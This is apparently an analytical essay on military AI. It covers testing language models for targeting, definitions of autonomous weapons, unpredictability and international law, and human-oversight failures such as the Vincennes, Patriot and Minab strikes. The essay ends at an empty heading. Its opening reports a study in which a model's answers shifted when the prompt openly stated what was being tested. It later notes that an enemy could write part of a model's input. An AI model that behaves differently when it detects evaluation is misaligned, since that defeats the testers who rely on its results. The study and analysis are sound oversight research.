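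A general-purpose model is harder to approve for military use than a frozen recogniser, because its behaviour in a test may not match its behaviour in the field. A frozen recogniser gives a picture the same score in both settings. A language model's input includes every word it receives, and a test can contain words that real use does not. Chupilkin tried only one unusually blunt sentence in a very simplified setting, so subtler hints could have a smaller effect. He recommends that testers compare results with and without an open statement of what they are testing.

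### Weapons and decision support

The American, Red Cross and Geneva definitions of an autonomous weapon all require a system to both select and engage a target. Maven produces lists and plans, and a person orders the attack, so it falls outside all three definitions, however strongly its output influences that person's choice. Directive 3000.09 requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, as NDTV notes in a republished Bloomberg report, but software that only recommends targets is neither. The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing" of the Agent Network without tying that testing to those reviews.

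Classifying a recogniser by where it runs can lead to odd results. It is part of a semi-autonomous weapon if it runs on a missile launcher and alerts the crew to possible targets. The same recogniser is decision support if it runs on a headquarters server and alerts a commander who can send any of a hundred launchers, although its errors could do more damage there.

One reason for the distinction is that a commander can reject a recommendation but can't take back a shot that a weapon has already fired. Another is that armed forces have used decision-support software since the 1970s, and much of it is only remotely connected to any attack. A survey, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), cites earlier work that supports using language models for military decision support, but only as aids to human operators.

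CSIS nevertheless argues that the definition of autonomous weapons should be extended to any agent that can select and engage targets without an operator, whether it sits inside a munition or commands munitions from elsewhere. It reasons that the American test depends on what a system does, not its physical form, so software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and orders drones to strike could meet that test.

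Ukraine's Delta illustrates the kind of software CSIS has in mind. Volunteers created it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and it now combines feeds from drones, satellites and sound detectors, keeps friendly drones out of each other's way and helps units tell friend from foe. People still order the strikes, but CSIS expects such software eventually to run the whole sequence from detection to attack. The Pentagon is at least considering this. According to Bloomberg, its April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

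There is a strong case for looking at the whole chain, because a mistake early in the process can go uncorrected through every later step. This seems to have happened with the out-of-date information behind a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. But the proposal has several weaknesses.

The most important problem with CSIS's proposed definition is that it would not cover today's systems, because it keeps the condition that the software acts without further human intervention, and Maven's recommendations need a person's approval. CSIS also writes that the directive would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That broader wording might include Maven, but it conflicts with the proposed definition and could also cover a program that schedules ammunition deliveries. Maven also handles supply and budget data, so officials would have to decide which parts of it are weapons.

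It is also unclear how much the change would add. If software orders a drone to attack without any person's approval, the software and the drone together already seem to fit the American definition. The Geneva group's phrase about weapons and components "operating together" covers this combination more explicitly. The advantage of the CSIS wording is that it would stop a developer from having the drone reviewed without the software that commands it.

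Frequent software changes are another difficulty. Michael observed that the leading AI model changes every month, "maybe every week". If Maven's language model were part of a weapon, each replacement might need a new review. Such reviews could be sensible, given how much models differ in the experiments, but they would either delay replacements or become a formality.

Finally, a weapon definition may be the wrong way to regulate decision-support software. The main worry about this software is how its recommendations affect the people who receive them, and a weapon review that checks whether a drone hits the right object would reveal little about that. Separate testing rules for targeting software could address those effects directly and apply even where a person approves every attack.

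### Can a general model become narrow?

Developers build and test a narrow system for a single bounded task. A developer could also restrict a general-purpose model to one task, such as labeling each picture "tank" or "not a tank". The question is whether that restriction makes the model testable in the same way as a narrow system.

Restricting a model's output does not limit which parts of the input affect its answer. The models in Chupilkin's study could reply only with a number from 0 to 100, yet one extra sentence in the input changed the number and the apparent reasons for it. Irrelevant details, such as words painted on a vehicle, could likewise affect a targeting model that must answer "tank" or "not a tank". If the model also reads captured documents, an enemy could write some of its input.

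Restricting the input as well can work. Suppose software fills in each of Chupilkin's five factors as low or high and passes nothing else to the model, leaving only 32 possible inputs. Testers could run each input 300 times, for 9,600 runs in all. If no failures occurred, they could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate for any given input was below about 1%. For testing purposes, a model restricted this way is narrow, provided nobody updates it afterwards.

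The number of combinations grows quickly, though. Twenty factors that can each be low or high make 1,048,576 combinations, and testing each combination 300 times would take about 315 million runs. A model that reads free text or photographs has far more possible inputs, so testers have to sample them, as they do with an ordinary recogniser. They can still do this for a single task, such as recognising vehicles in photographs, if they know roughly what the photographs will look like and prevent the model from doing anything else.

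Extra training does not turn a general-purpose model into a narrow one. Defense Llama, a Meta model that Scale AI adapted for military work, drafts courses of action, analyses adversaries and helps with strategic planning. It is more specialised than the original, but both its requests and its plans are still open-ended. Drinkall adds that developers find it hard to remove what a model has already learned, so the tendencies he measured may survive in military versions.

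An armed force that uses a general-purpose model only to recognise tanks loses most of the benefit of using one. Small models trained for recognition, like those of Ukraine's Avengers team, already do that job and suit the cheap computers on drones.

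## Unpredictability: the argument against fully autonomous weapons

Testers can approve a model more easily when they can predict what it will do, and prediction is also at the centre of the most common argument against fully autonomous weapons. "Fully autonomous" usually means that nobody can supervise or stop the weapon once it is active. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People may launch an attack only if they can foresee its effects well enough to aim it at a military target and limit the harm to civilians.
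2. With some autonomous weapons, nobody can foresee the effects that well.
3. Armed forces should therefore not use those weapons, or should use them only with a person in control during the attack.

The conclusion contains two proposals, a ban and human control. A ban deals with unpredictability whatever its cause, but human control helps only if the person can notice a mistake in time to prevent it, and neither premise establishes that.

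### Five sources of unpredictability

People who call a weapon unpredictable may mean any of several problems, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Sometimes a weapon fails because a part breaks. In October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun swung out of control while firing during a South African army exercise and killed nine soldiers. The official explanation was a sheared pin, though early reports blamed the gun's computer. Engineers cannot predict which gun will fail, but they can estimate how often such a part breaks and replace it in time.

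Unfamiliar conditions are harder to plan for in war because the enemy tries to create them. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime because opponents hack them, feed them false signals and set up decoys. Failure rates measured in testing cover only the conditions testers thought of, so they may not hold when the enemy creates others.

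Opaque software makes this worse because people cannot tell which conditions will cause errors. The designers of early heat-seeking missiles could list the likely false targets, but nobody can write a complete list for a large neural network. Wood and Rebera give the example of security staff whose opaque recogniser flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone looks at the video, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. If the same recogniser controls an autonomous weapon, nobody makes that check. The users also cannot set sensible limits in advance, because they do not know which mistakes to guard against.

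Even if the recogniser never made a mistake, the user would still not know which object the weapon will find, or when. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops and then returns to its owner. A weapon looking for that bus could identify it correctly after its return and kill the civilians on board. Further testing of the recogniser would not prevent this, because the recogniser would have made no mistake.

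Two simple machines can also become unpredictable when they interact. In 2011 two Amazon booksellers were using software to price the same out-of-print biology book. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's software set its price at 1.2706 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and one eventually passed $23 million. Each seller knew its own rule but could not predict the result without knowing the other's. On 6 May 2010 a similar process among automated trading programs contributed to the "flash crash", in which American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

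Opposing armed forces keep their software secret, so neither can test how its weapons will interact with the other's. A swarm belonging to one side can also behave in ways nobody designed, but its owner can at least test it beforehand.

### The legal form

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, or if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

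The ICRC reasons that a person who cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do is in effect "blind firing". It considers some weapons indiscriminate by nature and therefore always unlawful, including opaque weapons whose functioning can change after activation and probably complex swarms that rely on machine learning. A commander can also use a lawful weapon in an indiscriminate attack, for example by setting it to attack a type of troop carrier in an area where similar civilian vehicles are likely to pass.

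It matters where the line between these groups lies. According to the ICRC, a lawful weapon must be capable of lawful use in all of its normal or expected circumstances. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS set a lower bar, prohibiting weapons that are "inherently indiscriminate" or otherwise incapable of lawful use. Under that wording, a weapon that is safe over open ocean but dangerous near a town would remain lawful, and commanders would have to keep it at sea. The law treats large bombs similarly, since an air force may drop them on a desert base but not on a single building in a crowded city. The two tests also differ less if a navy adopts the weapon only for use at sea, because use near a town is then not an expected circumstance.

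The review of new weapons under Article 36 must determine whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers cannot determine this without knowing what the weapon will do, so unpredictability makes the review harder to carry out and may also be a reason for the weapon to fail it. Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body checks the result. The December draft also called for a review of later changes that significantly affect how a weapon chooses targets, which would presumably cover many retrained recognisers. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which is not a party to the protocol, said that each state would conduct reviews in line with its own obligations.

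The duty to verify targets is still hard to meet when a commander has chosen only a category of target. *Target Selection by Machines*, an article from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, points out that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but that this does not establish that the thing a sensor has detected is a launcher and not an ice-cream van. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so that person must judge in advance every strike it could make, over the whole area and period in which it operates. It proposes restricting the weapon so tightly that only lawful targets are likely to match its target profile.

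### The Geneva clauses

The December draft prohibited using lethal autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances of their use. The clause restricts particular uses, so the same weapon could be lawful in one place and unlawful in another.

Another clause called on states to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. A guidance filter that updates its estimate of the target's speed would presumably be acceptable, but a recogniser that learned to accept a new kind of truck as a target would have changed its target profile, which is surely a mission parameter. Many cases lie in between. In September the chair told delegations that he now used "material" throughout the text because words like "substantially"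 were ambiguous, according to another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Material" is probably not much clearer. Türkiye recorded its understanding that the clause still allows a weapon to act by itself within parameters a person has authorised beforehand.

The July 2026 draft had also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A weapon is traceable if investigators can reconstruct its behaviour afterwards. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped all four terms and that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the draft. The chair had already acknowledged that some delegations did not accept the four as agreed legal terms.

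Part of the idea remains. The chair's summary of the adopted report, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, mentions a requirement that people can understand the anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. The loss is smaller than it looks because article 51 is about effects, but reviewers now have no agreed list of properties to test for in the software.

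### The military form

Commanders have their own reasons to want predictable weapons. A weapon that attacks the wrong object may kill friendly troops, waste ammunition or reveal its users' position. Directive 3000.09 therefore aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed seven principles for autonomous functions with much the same aim (CNAS, 2021).

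Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the directive and later joined CNAS, has developed this argument furthest. He compares weapons by the damage they could do before a person regained control. If an operator approves every shot, a software fault may cause one wrong strike before the operator stops firing. A faulty autonomous weapon may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition, and so may hundreds of others with the same software. The autonomous weapon can therefore be more dangerous even if it fails less often.

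Scharre also warns of escalation at machine speed, or "flash war". Suppose two rival navies send armed robotic boats into disputed waters, and the software on both sides returns fire automatically. One boat mistakes a turn for an attack and shoots. The others respond, and both sides lose vessels before any officer understands how the fighting began. After the flash crash, American regulators extended automatic trading pauses to individual shares, but rival navies have no common authority that can halt both sides.

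This part of the argument relies on analogy, since no publicly known war has started this way. Physical weapons also differ from trading programs because they take time to travel and run out. The danger seems greatest where many fast weapons face each other at close range during a crisis. It is much smaller for a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, and waiting for a person to approve each shot from such a gun could mean losing the ship.

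### How much a commander must foresee

The premise that attackers must foresee the effects of an attack cannot mean that they must foresee every detail. An unguided artillery shell fired at long range may land a couple of hundred metres from its aim point, and the crew knows only the usual spread, not where a particular shell will fall. They may lawfully fire at a trench in open country, but the same spread could make it unlawful to fire at a command post beside a hospital.

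An autonomous weapon therefore fails the legal test if it might hit unlawful targets and its user cannot make those strikes sufficiently unlikely. It does not fail just because the user cannot name the object it will hit. The ICRC sometimes demands more, writing that "any and all possible strikes" must comply with the law. Taken literally, this would rule out guided missiles too, since any of them can go astray. Elsewhere in the same paper, the ICRC asks that the user be "reasonably satisfied", a standard people can meet.

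### People are unpredictable too

On 3 October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that they had mistaken for a building held by the Taliban. They killed 42 people. No test of the crew had predicted this mistake, and armies routinely deploy soldiers without being able to trace how their brains reach a decision. So being unable to trace how a weapon reaches a decision cannot be a sufficient reason to forbid it.

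The better reply is that identical machines tend to fail together. Suppose 100 crews each attack one target, and each independently has a 1% chance of making a mistake. On average there will be one wrong attack, and the chance of five or more is about 0.3%. Now suppose 100 drones each attack one target on the same day, using a shared recogniser that works perfectly except in conditions that occur on one day in 100, when it fails in every drone. The average is still one wrong attack, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 attacks will be wrong.

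Real cases fall between these extremes. Bad intelligence can mislead many crews at once, and a shared recogniser rarely fails on every object. Developers can also fix a fault in shared software on every drone with a single update. But an average error rate doesn't show how bad the worst day could be, which is a good reason for a force to limit how many drones it sends out together, at least until it has experience with them.

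### An error rate without an explanation

A commander could rely on a recogniser that nobody can explain if tests had shown how often it fails. Doctors similarly relied on experience of aspirin's effects, prescribing it for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out in 1971 how it acts.

This argument is convincing for some weapons, and it weakens the ICRC's demand that users be able to explain a weapon's effects as well as predict them. But unlike an illness treated with aspirin, an enemy can study a weapon in order to defeat it. An error rate holds only for conditions like those of the tests, and an explanation helps people recognise when conditions have changed too much for the rate to apply. Explanation therefore matters more when the enemy can influence what the weapon senses. A measured error rate may be enough for a gun that defends a ship against missiles far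 from land, but not for a drone over a contested town.

Wood and Rebera suggest that good judgment can partly make up for opacity, so an experienced officer with some basic knowledge of a system can use it responsibly without fully understanding it. For example, an officer who has seen a drone's recogniser confuse harvesters with armoured vehicles might ground the drone during the harvest. This is sensible, but it works best for mistakes somebody has already noticed, and each retraining makes some of the officer's experience outdated. If the drone flies beyond radio range, the officer can only use that judgment before launch.

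### Limits on area, time and target type

Armed forces already restrict most autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against missiles, radars or warships, and mostly where no civilians are present. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor. The December draft listed limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements.

A simple model illustrates why these limits work. Let r be the average number of objects per square kilometre per hour that would wrongly trigger the weapon. Then:

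expected wrong triggers = r × area × time

If these objects turn up independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−r × area × time). The figures below are invented, based on the assumption that far fewer civilian objects resemble a tank than resemble an army truck.

| Target type | r | Area | Time | Chance of at least one wrong trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army trucks | 0.01 | 100 km² | 6 hours | 99.8% |
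| Army trucks | 0.01 | 1 km² | 10 minutes | 0.17% |
| Tanks | 0.00001 | 100 km² | 6 hours | 0.6% |
| Tanks | 0.00001 | 1 km² | 10 minutes | 0.0002% |

The type of target also matters legally. Tanks and warships are military objectives "by nature", whereas a truck or a hotel is one only while an army uses it. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives by nature because their status rarely changes between activation and strike. In its August working paper, the ICRC complained that the Geneva draft no longer included this restriction and asked states to restore it.

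The model is only as accurate as the user's estimate of r, and r can change suddenly, for instance when an evacuation order fills the roads. A short time limit helps here as well. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car can reach the area from about 8 kilometres away in ten minutes and from 300 kilometres away in six hours, so a commander can check the surrounding roads for a ten-minute attack but not for a six-hour one.

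Limits cannot deal with every change. A tank remains a military objective by nature, but its crew may have climbed out with their hands raised. Such changes are common with weapons that target people. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders becomes protected within seconds, and no limit on area or duration can account for that. The ICRC also points out that there is no single agreed gesture of surrender, and that a soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to shoot. It therefore wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The argument from unpredictability is much stronger against these weapons than against those that target vehicles.

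### What the landmine shows

A landmine is unpredictable even though an engineer can explain and test its whole mechanism, because nobody can say who will step on it or when. It covers only a tiny area, but it has no limit on time or target type, since it stays active for years and almost anyone is heavy enough to trigger it.

Governments first tried to add the missing limits. A protocol revised in 1996 requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. Armed forces must keep longer-lasting anti-personnel mines inside marked, fenced and monitored areas. The following year most states agreed to a treaty banning anti-personnel mines entirely, although Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left it because of the threat from Russia. Anti-vehicle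 mines are still lawful, subject to restrictions.

The ICRC cites this history in favour of a ban on some autonomous weapons. It is a good reason to worry that armies may not maintain limits once the fighting has moved on. The comparison fits a weapon left in the ground better than a drone with a 40-minute battery, which stops operating when the battery runs out, whatever its users do.

### Which conclusion survives

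The argument supports a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can bound in any realistic use. Weapons that learn new targets during a mission are the clearest candidates because, as Lundgren and Wood argue, states almost certainly could not test them properly. Separate hand-written software could keep even these weapons inside a fixed area, which might limit the harm well enough over an empty stretch of ocean. But reviewers would still have to approve a target profile that could change afterwards.

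The unpredictability argument supports strict limits on area, time, target type and number of attacks for most autonomous weapons, but it does not justify banning all of them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that the principle of distinction restricts when and where armed forces may use these weapons but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. Many governments favour banning some autonomous weapons and limiting others, which Switzerland called the "two-tier approach" during the September talks. Russia sees no convincing case for additional bans or limits.

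In November 2026 the parties to the Geneva convention agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC then repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

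The case for keeping a person present throughout is narrower. Limits set before launch can do most of what a supervisor would do when a missile flies for six minutes toward an empty stretch of sea. They do much less when a drone circles for hours above a road that civilians use, and there a person with a clear picture and a working link could stop an attack that nobody foresaw. To control the risk of escalation, an officer needs the authority and communications to halt a whole force, but need not watch each weapon.

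## Human oversight: when a person can change the outcome

A person who oversees a weapon makes a difference only if they would sometimes stop an attack and can do so in time. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. An officer who approves all 1,000 is in the loop by the usual definition, but all 50 wrong attacks still go ahead. An officer who rejects 30 of the wrong targets and 40 of the 950 right ones reduces the wrong attacks to 20 but gives up 40 useful ones. Armed forces rarely publish such numbers, so outsiders have to rely on accident inquiries and laboratory experiments.

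### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the same source as the recommendation. If software marks a building as a barracks because a database lists it as one, an officer who consults the database will agree with the software. A recent photograph might show that the building is not a barracks.

The reviewer also needs enough time to examine the evidence and to give an order to stop that takes effect before the weapon strikes. A competent reviewer knows the task well enough to form an opinion without the machine, and knows roughly where the machine goes wrong.

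The reviewer also needs authority to refuse. An officer may formally have this authority but lose it in practice if superiors expect a certain number of strikes a day. A junior analyst who notices a mistake needs a way to get the correction to the people planning the attack.

Human oversight depends on expertise, time, authority and information, and a serious lack of any one can make the others ineffective. An expert with an hour to decide and full authority to refuse will still approve an outdated database entry if the database is all they can consult.

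### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles to them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, that describes the decision almost minute by minute.

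The *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military and civilian aircraft, and flew toward the ship. A sailor queried the aircraft's transponder and got a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from another aircraft, because the equipment kept querying the area around the airfield unless somebody adjusted it by hand. The sailor reported the aircraft as an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the identification. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

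Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. When the aircraft was 12 to 15 nautical miles away, the sailor who relayed tracking information began reporting that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might, but it was actually climbing. Twenty to thirty seconds after the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire.

Crowe concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew had misread its data on altitude, speed and bearing. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but it is unclear whether they reached that view independently. Crowe judged that the captain had acted reasonably and doubted that the altitude report had been decisive. But Crowe was not a disinterested judge, because he had given an inaccurate first public account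 himself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had described the airliner as diving outside its usual air corridor at more than 500 miles per hour. The investigators found that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

The correct altitude was available in the control room throughout, but the captain relied on spoken reports that he had no time to check. Crowe recommended looking into a display that would directly show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

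In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) treat the case as one of too little trust in a machine, writing that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft and the crew did not recognise this. But Crowe wrote in his review that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that to human judgment. If he was right, the crew misread correct numbers rather than overruling a correct identification, and a clearer display would have helped more than more trust in the system.

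### The Patriot shootings, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified both aircraft as incoming missiles.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the board described a series of human and machine failures and faulted the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software, which did not suit the mission. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode, and critics said that training consisted of rote drills. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it.

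In some of the incidents, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, in which the software proposes a target and a person confirms it, and the operator confirmed a wrong target. These operators were in the loop and had the authority to refuse, but they had little time, and their training had not prepared them to doubt the classification on the screen.

The US Navy runs Aegis differently. Several qualified sailors help identify a contact, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for querying aircraft might malfunction. Such scepticism would have helped the Patriot crews, but it did not prevent the shooting down of Flight 655, because even sceptical sailors can pass on a wrong number when they have only minutes.

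### The dispute over Lavender

The dispute over Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza as possible targets, is mainly about how long people spend reviewing each target. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each one, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli army replied that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

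Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". Relying on a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. They say this in a footnote without examining the evidence in detail, and no public inquiry has settled the question.

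The two explanations are compatible. A commander who accepts a lower confidence level lets more wrong names onto the list, so the reviewers have more mistakes to find. The length of a review is also not enough to judge it. Twenty seconds could be adequate for a final look at a file that other analysts had already verified. A reviewer who checks only whether the target is male would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a man who had been given a fighter's old phone.

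### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry. The fullest account of it, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials who were involved.

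The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a military facility.

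Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, with other possible targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists had once taken hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected the software to flag outdated information, though the officials did not know why.

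Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and it might not have caught the mistake.

People disagree about how much AI is to blame. The officials cite heavy reliance on Maven as one of several causes. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (March 2026). The head of Central Command has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack, and nothing published shows that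 AI chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

All of these accounts are consistent with a person having made the decision, so human involvement alone does not resolve the dispute. People made the database error years before the war. But if the officials are right, some staff assumed that the software was checking for outdated entries, while its maker considered that the government's job. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This shows that such a check was possible, but not that the contract required one.

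United Nations investigators found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". They saw reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

### Eighty-six seconds

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a single reviewer who never took a break would have had about 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. More generally:

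seconds per target = reviewers × hours each works × 3,600 ÷ targets

Twenty reviewers working 12 hours each would have had 14.4 minutes per target. Giving every target half an hour would have taken about 42 reviewers on 12-hour shifts, which is not many for a military command with thousands of staff.

The actual time spent reviewing each target is unknown. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers, and they did much of their work before the first day, since planners had already put the Minab site on the list. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander may also spend very different lengths of time on the same target. A Palantir executive claimed that one person can now plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, or one every 14.4 seconds, but planning a strike is a different task from verifying its target.

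Extra time would not have been enough at Minab, because a reviewer with only the database would probably have approved the school as a target even after an hour. With a recent satellite image, a reviewer might have noticed the football pitch even in 86 seconds.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

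In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

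People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with a modest background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, changing an answer is sometimes right, and these participants had reason to seek help, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds.

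Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Trials in which people followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Same, counting only trials with wrong advice, adjusted for background | 18.2% | 8.3% |
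| Trials classed as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often, and they gave more weight to advice from a source described as well tested. Military training may explain this, but the cadets were also much better at the task to begin with. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

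The last row needs caution. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce only about 524 trials with advice, whether or not the AI agreed with the person. The study counts 516, so it seems to include cases of agreement. If so, many of those who "rejected" correct advice were keeping an answer that was already right.

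Other experiments found much stronger effects. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as enemy or civilian for 0.65 seconds, and then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot then gave an opinion that, unknown to participants, was random. When the robot disagreed with them, a laboratory group of 135 people reversed their answers 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. An online group of 423 reversed their answers 67% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%.

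The studies' results probably differ partly because participants had different amounts of independent information. In the easier aircraft rounds, cadets could compare the picture with a guide to the identifying features, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to weigh against the robot's confident statement. The tasks also differed in other ways, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that theirs does not resemble real military procedure.

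Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss a problem.

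In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, then saw the answer of a simulated system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. The system's help raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's. They overruled some of its correct answers and accepted some of its wrong ones. People who saw the faces for two seconds changed their answers more often than those who had ten, but the study included too few system errors to establish whether time pressure made people accept more of them.

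Better design may help. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, the software gave advice only when it differed from the person's answer. When the person was right and the advice was wrong, people kept their answer 84% of the time. Overall accuracy did not clearly improve, though, because people also resisted some good advice. Fatigue is another difficulty for staff working around the clock. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a test of undersea threat detection, automatic cues did not improve detection, and tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

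People may also be readier to defer to a machine about what is in a picture than about a moral question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, participants in a military ethics exercise often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none reported following it blindly.

Most of this evidence comes from civilians doing simplified tasks. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that about a third of the experiments it covered used a simulated AI. Armed forces could get better evidence by adding known mistakes to the target lists that staff review in exercises and counting how many the staff catch. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

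### When a person is too slow or out of reach

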